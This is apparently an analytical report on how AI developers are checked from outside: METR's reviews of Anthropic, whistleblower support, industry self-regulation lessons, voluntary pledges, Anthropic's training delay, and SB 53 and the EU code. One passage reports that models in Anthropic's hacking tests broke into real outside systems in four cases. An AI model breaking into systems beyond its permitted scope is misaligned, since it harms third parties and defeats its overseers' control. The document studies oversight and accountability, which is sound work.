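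METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought they might already have crossed that threshold. METR published this view almost four months after that date, too late to affect how Anthropic used the models that summer.

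In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other developers can copy methods that work, independent scientists can reach their own conclusions, and everyone can judge whether the evaluators were any good. METR tried to do this when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, though it did not publish its prompts or code. The November redactions fell well short of this ideal, but Anthropic's reason for them is serious, since details that help competitors build more capable models faster could themselves increase the danger.

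Outside scrutiny can also help before anyone writes a review. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which a model had broken into real outside systems. The search had missed some records, which staff found in August while collecting material METR had requested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these records contained a fourth break-in. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. Anthropic might eventually have found the fourth case without METR's request.

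### Groups founded by former staff

Some of the people best able to assess an AI developer used to work for one. Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the October review, was a researcher at OpenAI before she founded METR.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until he left to work more independently, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI develops standards for audits but does not conduct them itself. Its first large paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit with limited access to assurance reliable enough for governments to use in enforcing a treaty. METR's October review, which relied on a single company document, would rank near the bottom of this scale.

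Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI the same year as Brundage, founded the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI. Its best-known publication, *AI 2027*, is a detailed scenario of how AI could come to automate its own development. Outsiders can compare the scenario's dates with actual events. Mowshowitz judged that METR's November estimate put progress several months ahead of the scenario.

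Former staff know which questions to ask and which documents should exist, but their knowledge goes out of date. Someone who left in 2024 has no first-hand knowledge of the safety structure that OpenAI set up in 2026, and former colleagues may hesitate to describe it.

### Support for whistleblowers

Employees can reveal problems that a company would leave out of any report. The clearest result so far came in May 2024, after former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo made public the company's lifelong ban on criticism by former staff, and OpenAI told them it would not enforce it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

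The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, runs a service that lets employees ask independent experts questions anonymously. This can help someone who has seen a worrying test result and is unsure whether it is serious enough to report. The group has also urged developers to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the AI Safety Index to have published its full policy.

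Tomek Korbak's account of why OpenAI fired him concerns what staff may tell an evaluator. A published policy does not settle that question, and neither do new laws that protect people who report dangers to the authorities.

### Independence and power

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No" and gives reasons that vary in strength.

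Gyges is most persuasive on authority. A bank supervisor works for the state, and a bank cannot opt out of supervision. Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement, and METR cannot order the company to hand over a document or delay a model.

Having few staff limits how much outside groups can assess. Anthropic employs thousands of people, while only some of METR's staff of about 35 assess models. A team of six with good access can investigate a few questions in depth, but it cannot follow everything that thousands of engineers and their AI agents do.

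The evidence on money is mixed. METR does not accept cash from AI companies for its work, but it does accept free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Evaluators need to use the models, so a donor or government would have to pay if the companies charged for access. Gyges also points to $10 million that METR received through a programme of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme was funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors intended the money for METR all along, but admits to having no proof.

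METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of the companies' employees. An accounting firm with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit. But METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, which suggests that friendship does not decide its verdicts.

An assessor's need for good working relationships may affect its reports without making its findings false. In its account of the four-company pilot, METR wrote that this need had influenced the project's design. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither fully defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but the absence of a criticism does not mean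 the reviewers had none.

This kind of review also covers only companies that consent to it. The four that joined the pilot received the four highest grades in the AI Safety Index that summer. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all received failing grades, did not join. METR had also agreed to let the four participants withdraw silently at any time before they approved the use of their confidential information.

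## Whether corporate self-governance lasts

AI developers can withdraw from outside reviews at any time and rewrite most of their own safety rules. Researchers who study such self-governance in other industries usually call it self-regulation. One of the best tests of it comes from the American chemical industry, where factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government. Outsiders could therefore check whether companies that joined a voluntary programme polluted less.

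### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main U.S. trade body, created Responsible Care in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed after several accidents, especially the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. The association required its roughly 180 member companies to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

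The codes required each company to have, for example, a plan for reducing waste, but the company decided how much to cut. Members assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested two opposing predictions about such a programme. Optimists expected members to improve because they would shame the worst polluters, adopt new values and share useful techniques. Pessimists expected companies to join for the reputation and then make less effort.

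The researchers used emissions reports from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, for the years 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Since large plants pollute more than small ones, they then compared each plant with what was normal for its size and type of product in that year:

relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions predicted from size and sector

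A company improved if its relative emissions fell from one year to the next. On average, members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than similar companies, and they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between companies. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

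The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that members may have looked dirtier at first because they reported their emissions more carefully.

King and Lenox explain the disappointing result by arguing that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen". When every company signs the same text, outsiders find it harder to tell a careful company from a careless one. The nuclear power industry did better with a similar body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessments of members, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation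 may need penalties from "informed outsiders", such as regulators, independent certifiers, journalists or non-profits.

By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote that a federal report had credited the research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). Self-regulation can evidently improve after it fails, though in this case it took more than ten years and public data of a kind that AI developers don't have to provide.

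### Companies that keep their promises

Government inspection also affects whether a company carries out a voluntary promise. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They looked at whether sites that had told the government they would monitor their own compliance went on to obey the law better.

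Sites were more likely to keep their promises when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, but less likely when they had made those promises under an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible because a company that volunteers may believe in its promise, while a threatened one may only want to satisfy the regulator, and regular inspection reminds both of what they promised.

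Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. If the same holds for technology companies, voluntary commitments will work best at companies that already obey the law and so have the least need for them.

### A formal role for outside groups

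Regulators have weaknesses of their own. An inspector who deals with the same company for years learns to solve problems with it cooperatively, but the same familiarity makes it easier for the company to win the inspector over or even bribe them. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, proposed adding a public interest group, such as a consumer or environmental organisation, as a third party with three powers:

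- It would see all the information the regulator sees.
- It would have a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
- It could sue or prosecute the company under the same law as the regulator.

The power to sue matters even if the group seldom uses it. A regulator that let a company off lightly would know that someone else could bring the case, and could expect public criticism for failing to bring it. In *Responsive regulation*, John Braithwaite still holds that without a third party, "regulation will be captured and corrupted by money power."

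Companies could win over the public interest group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for the role. A group that became too friendly with the industry would then risk losing its seat. Small groups would not have to attend everything. In the early 1980s an Australian consumer federation took seats on only about 50 committees that wrote product standards. It sometimes turned down a seat but asked for drafts and minutes, so the committee knew the federation might still step in.

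*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the proposal, argues that it underestimates the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence and is therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the public better. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves called their case "purely theoretical".

Parts of the idea now exist in Europe. Under the DSA, vetted researchers can apply for companies' internal data, and Democracy Reporting International was able to sue X over access to public data. No AI developer has to deal with a group that holds all three powers. METR comes closest on information, but it has access at Anthropic only because the company invited it.

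### The position of safety staff

Safety staff see more than any outsider, so they could also act as a check on companies by speaking up, but interviews suggest that this check is unreliable. For *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025), Moran and colleagues interviewed trust and safety workers at several platforms about layoffs, reorganisations and political attacks on moderation. The workers described narrower duties and unstable careers, and the researchers argue that the profession may be at risk. Workers who doubt that their jobs will exist next year have less reason to work on problems that will take two years to fix.

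AI ethics staff face similar difficulties. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in the technology industry. Many had to persuade colleagues one at a time, because their companies had published principles without giving anyone the authority to enforce them. Product launches took priority, and ethical problems were hard to express in the metrics companies used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that staff relied on to get anything changed.

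Staff who raised problems therefore risked losing their jobs or damaging their standing with a product team, and the researchers found that this weighed most on people from marginalised groups. Both studies rely on people who agreed to be interviewed, so they cannot show how common these experiences are, but they help explain why so few employees object in public when a company closes a team.

Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes this silence at TrustCon, the profession's annual conference. Workers said they feared for their jobs and sometimes their physical safety, and some had never expected much of their employers. Many also said their daily work had changed little. New laws had forced companies to pay attention to child safety, and staff were working on age checks and tools to detect grooming.

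Platformer partly blames the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) for the lack of public protest. The newsletter argues that the law sped up the change in trust and safety work from an idealistic effort to protect human rights into "a dull compliance regime". Companies concentrated on satisfying European regulators and could relax their efforts in the United States, where the law requires much less of them. Platformer warns that trust and safety may come to resemble human resources, a department that claims to help people but mainly protects the company from lawsuits.

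The argument is persuasive about motivation, since a team that exists to satisfy a law has little reason to do more than the law demands. It is less persuasive as a reason to prefer voluntary work. Staff at Twitter had far more freedom to pursue ideals in 2022, but most of the safety engineers were gone seven months after a new owner arrived. X and TikTok still cut moderators under the DSA, but the law forced them to publish the numbers. Governments have also passed many new laws on child safety, the subject on which the workers at TrustCon were busiest.

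### The White House commitments of 2023

AI developers made their first major set of promises to a government in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, accepted eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in 2024, but xAI never signed. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and empower their trust and safety teams.

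In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered each question for each of the 16 companies, using documents the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

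The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The average is slightly inflated because four of the questions concerned labels for AI-generated sound and pictures, and the eight companies that made no models for generating them received all four points automatically. Without those points, the companies together would have earned almost exactly half of the available total.

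Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, though some of them may have had good security that they didn't describe for fear of helping thieves. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI developer, earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams. A company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google qualified partly because its documents described safety assessments before launch. It divided its Responsible Innovation team that same year. OpenAI did not earn the point, despite its high total.

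A company could miss a point without having broken its word, because the commitments mostly did not require it to publish evidence. It could also earn a point for something it would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments say exactly what counts as compliance, and suggest that companies report, six months after signing, what they have done. The White House had asked for neither, so for most of the promises nobody could establish whether a company had kept them.

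### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was much more specific. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company committed to pausing the training of more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up with them, even if no competitor did the same. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. In the new version of the policy, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised regular risk reports, including the one METR reviewed in October.

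Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because competitors would carry on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, and admitting that a promise no longer makes sense is more honest than keeping it on paper while ignoring it.

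However, competition was already intense in 2023, and a promise to pause has little value unless the company keeps it when pausing would mean falling behind competitors. Google gave global competition as a reason when it dropped its weapons pledge. OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, which suggests that a company can also break a specific commitment without announcing a change. Anthropic at least changed its policy openly, so critics could respond.

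They did so on 18 November 2026, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of racing to be the first to build the self-improving AI it warned against. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to have all wanted Anthropic to do the same thing.

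### The delay of November 2026

Twelve days later, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei presented his new essay as the second part of one he wrote in September, which called for a slowdown in AI development.

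Anthropic wanted the six-week pause in pretraining mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

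In a comment on the same post, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to alignment and safety. If the move lasts, it will be one of the few recent cases of a large developer reassigning staff towards safety. Amodei also said that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research.

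Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay and its competitors have not stopped. Amodei's description may also be fair, since he was talking about the delay's effect on Anthropic, and six weeks can hurt one company without slowing the whole field much.

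Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but set out the group's disagreements. The group thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The United States does not have a lead that long over China, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

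The delay and OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 show that companies can restrain themselves without an order from a regulator. The critics' statement probably did not cause Anthropic's decision, because the company had planned to begin training in November and the essay describes a choice it had already made. But nothing obliges Anthropic to wait until January. It set the standard that the next model must meet, it will judge whether the model meets it, and it could start early without breaking any law.

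Such a delay would be binding only if someone other than Anthropic could check the standard and punish a breach. The rule would also have to apply to competitors, or Anthropic could repeat its February argument as soon as one of them moved ahead. Companies cannot easily arrange this among themselves because, as King and Lenox noted, competition law often limits the penalties that members of an industry can impose on one another. Legislation is therefore the more practical route.

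Amodei wants legislation too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei proposed, which cover risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-level access, measures to pace development, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their own successors. Requiring embedded evaluators would turn METR's invitation into a right of access. It would still fall short of Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal unless those evaluators could also take a company to court.

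### Promises that have become law

California and the EU now legally require some of what developers used to promise. California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The EU's AI Act sets out general duties, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains in detail how developers can meet them.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
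| Enforcer | California's attorney general | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The number of operations measures how much computing a company uses to train a model. Both laws address catastrophic or large-scale risks from the most capable models, so neither would protect a team that moderates posts or checks an image generator for bias.

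### What SB 53 would mean for a safety team

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the rules. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about how well it complies. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

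The law does not require a company to have a safety team, so whether closing one is a breach depends on what the company has written in its framework. For example, a company might promise in its framework that a separate team will test every new model for hacking skills and report to the board. If the company closed that team and released its next model without those tests, the attorney general could seek a fine. But the company could rewrite the framework first, and would then have 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

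SB 53 therefore makes it harder to drop a promise quietly but does not stop a company from dropping it. It also gives lawyers a reason to describe staffing vaguely, because a company cannot violate its framework by closing a team the framework never named. A company can keep its more ambitious promises out of the framework the law requires. Anthropic, for example, published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it did not prevent the change.

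Reorganisations could also affect whistleblower protection under SB 53. The law bars retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher moved from a safety team to a product team might lose that protection. The law covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so it would give little help to an employee in the position Tomek Korbak describes.

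The maximum fine is small for companies of this size, and the law may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

### What the EU code says about responsibility and resources

The EU code deals with staffing much more directly. Under its safety and security chapter, companies are to define who is responsible for managing systemic risks at every level of the organisation. Senior management must make sure those people have appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI has signed the code, so if it now failed to give a safety team the computing power its work required, the AI Office could cite a specific passage.

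The code also describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough. A board committee or independent body oversees the risks, and the executives who run research and products answer for the risks they create. Another executive, who runs neither, supports and monitors their work. The reasoning is similar to the argument for a separate safety team, but the arrangement concerns a senior manager and leaves the company free to organise everyone below that level.

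Closing a team would not breach the code if the company gave the team's duties to other people with enough time and authority to do them. It could breach the code if nobody took over one of those duties, or if the remaining staff were clearly too few for the risks. The code sets no minimum number of staff, so the AI Office will face the same problem as regulators who police moderation.

The code could be used to assess changes such as OpenAI's merger of its safety and research organisations in July 2026. If the only executive monitoring risk also runs research, OpenAI cannot rely on the presumption and would have to show that its structure works equally well. Its board committee under Zico Kolter might satisfy the code's provision on oversight, but it would not replace an independent executive.

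The code contains a version of the pledge that Anthropic abandoned. Signatories agree to continue developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set the criteria for that judgement themselves, so a company under pressure could loosen them. But it has to send the AI Office an unredacted copy of each new version of its framework, and the office can ask for an explanation.

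Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty. The AI Act still binds Meta, which has to show by other means that it meets the same duties.

Outside groups get less information under the EU code than the AI Office does. Companies send the office their full frameworks and risk reports but need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, but a non-profit that hears a company has closed its safety team has no such power. The non-profit can write to the office, but it has no right to see the company's answer.
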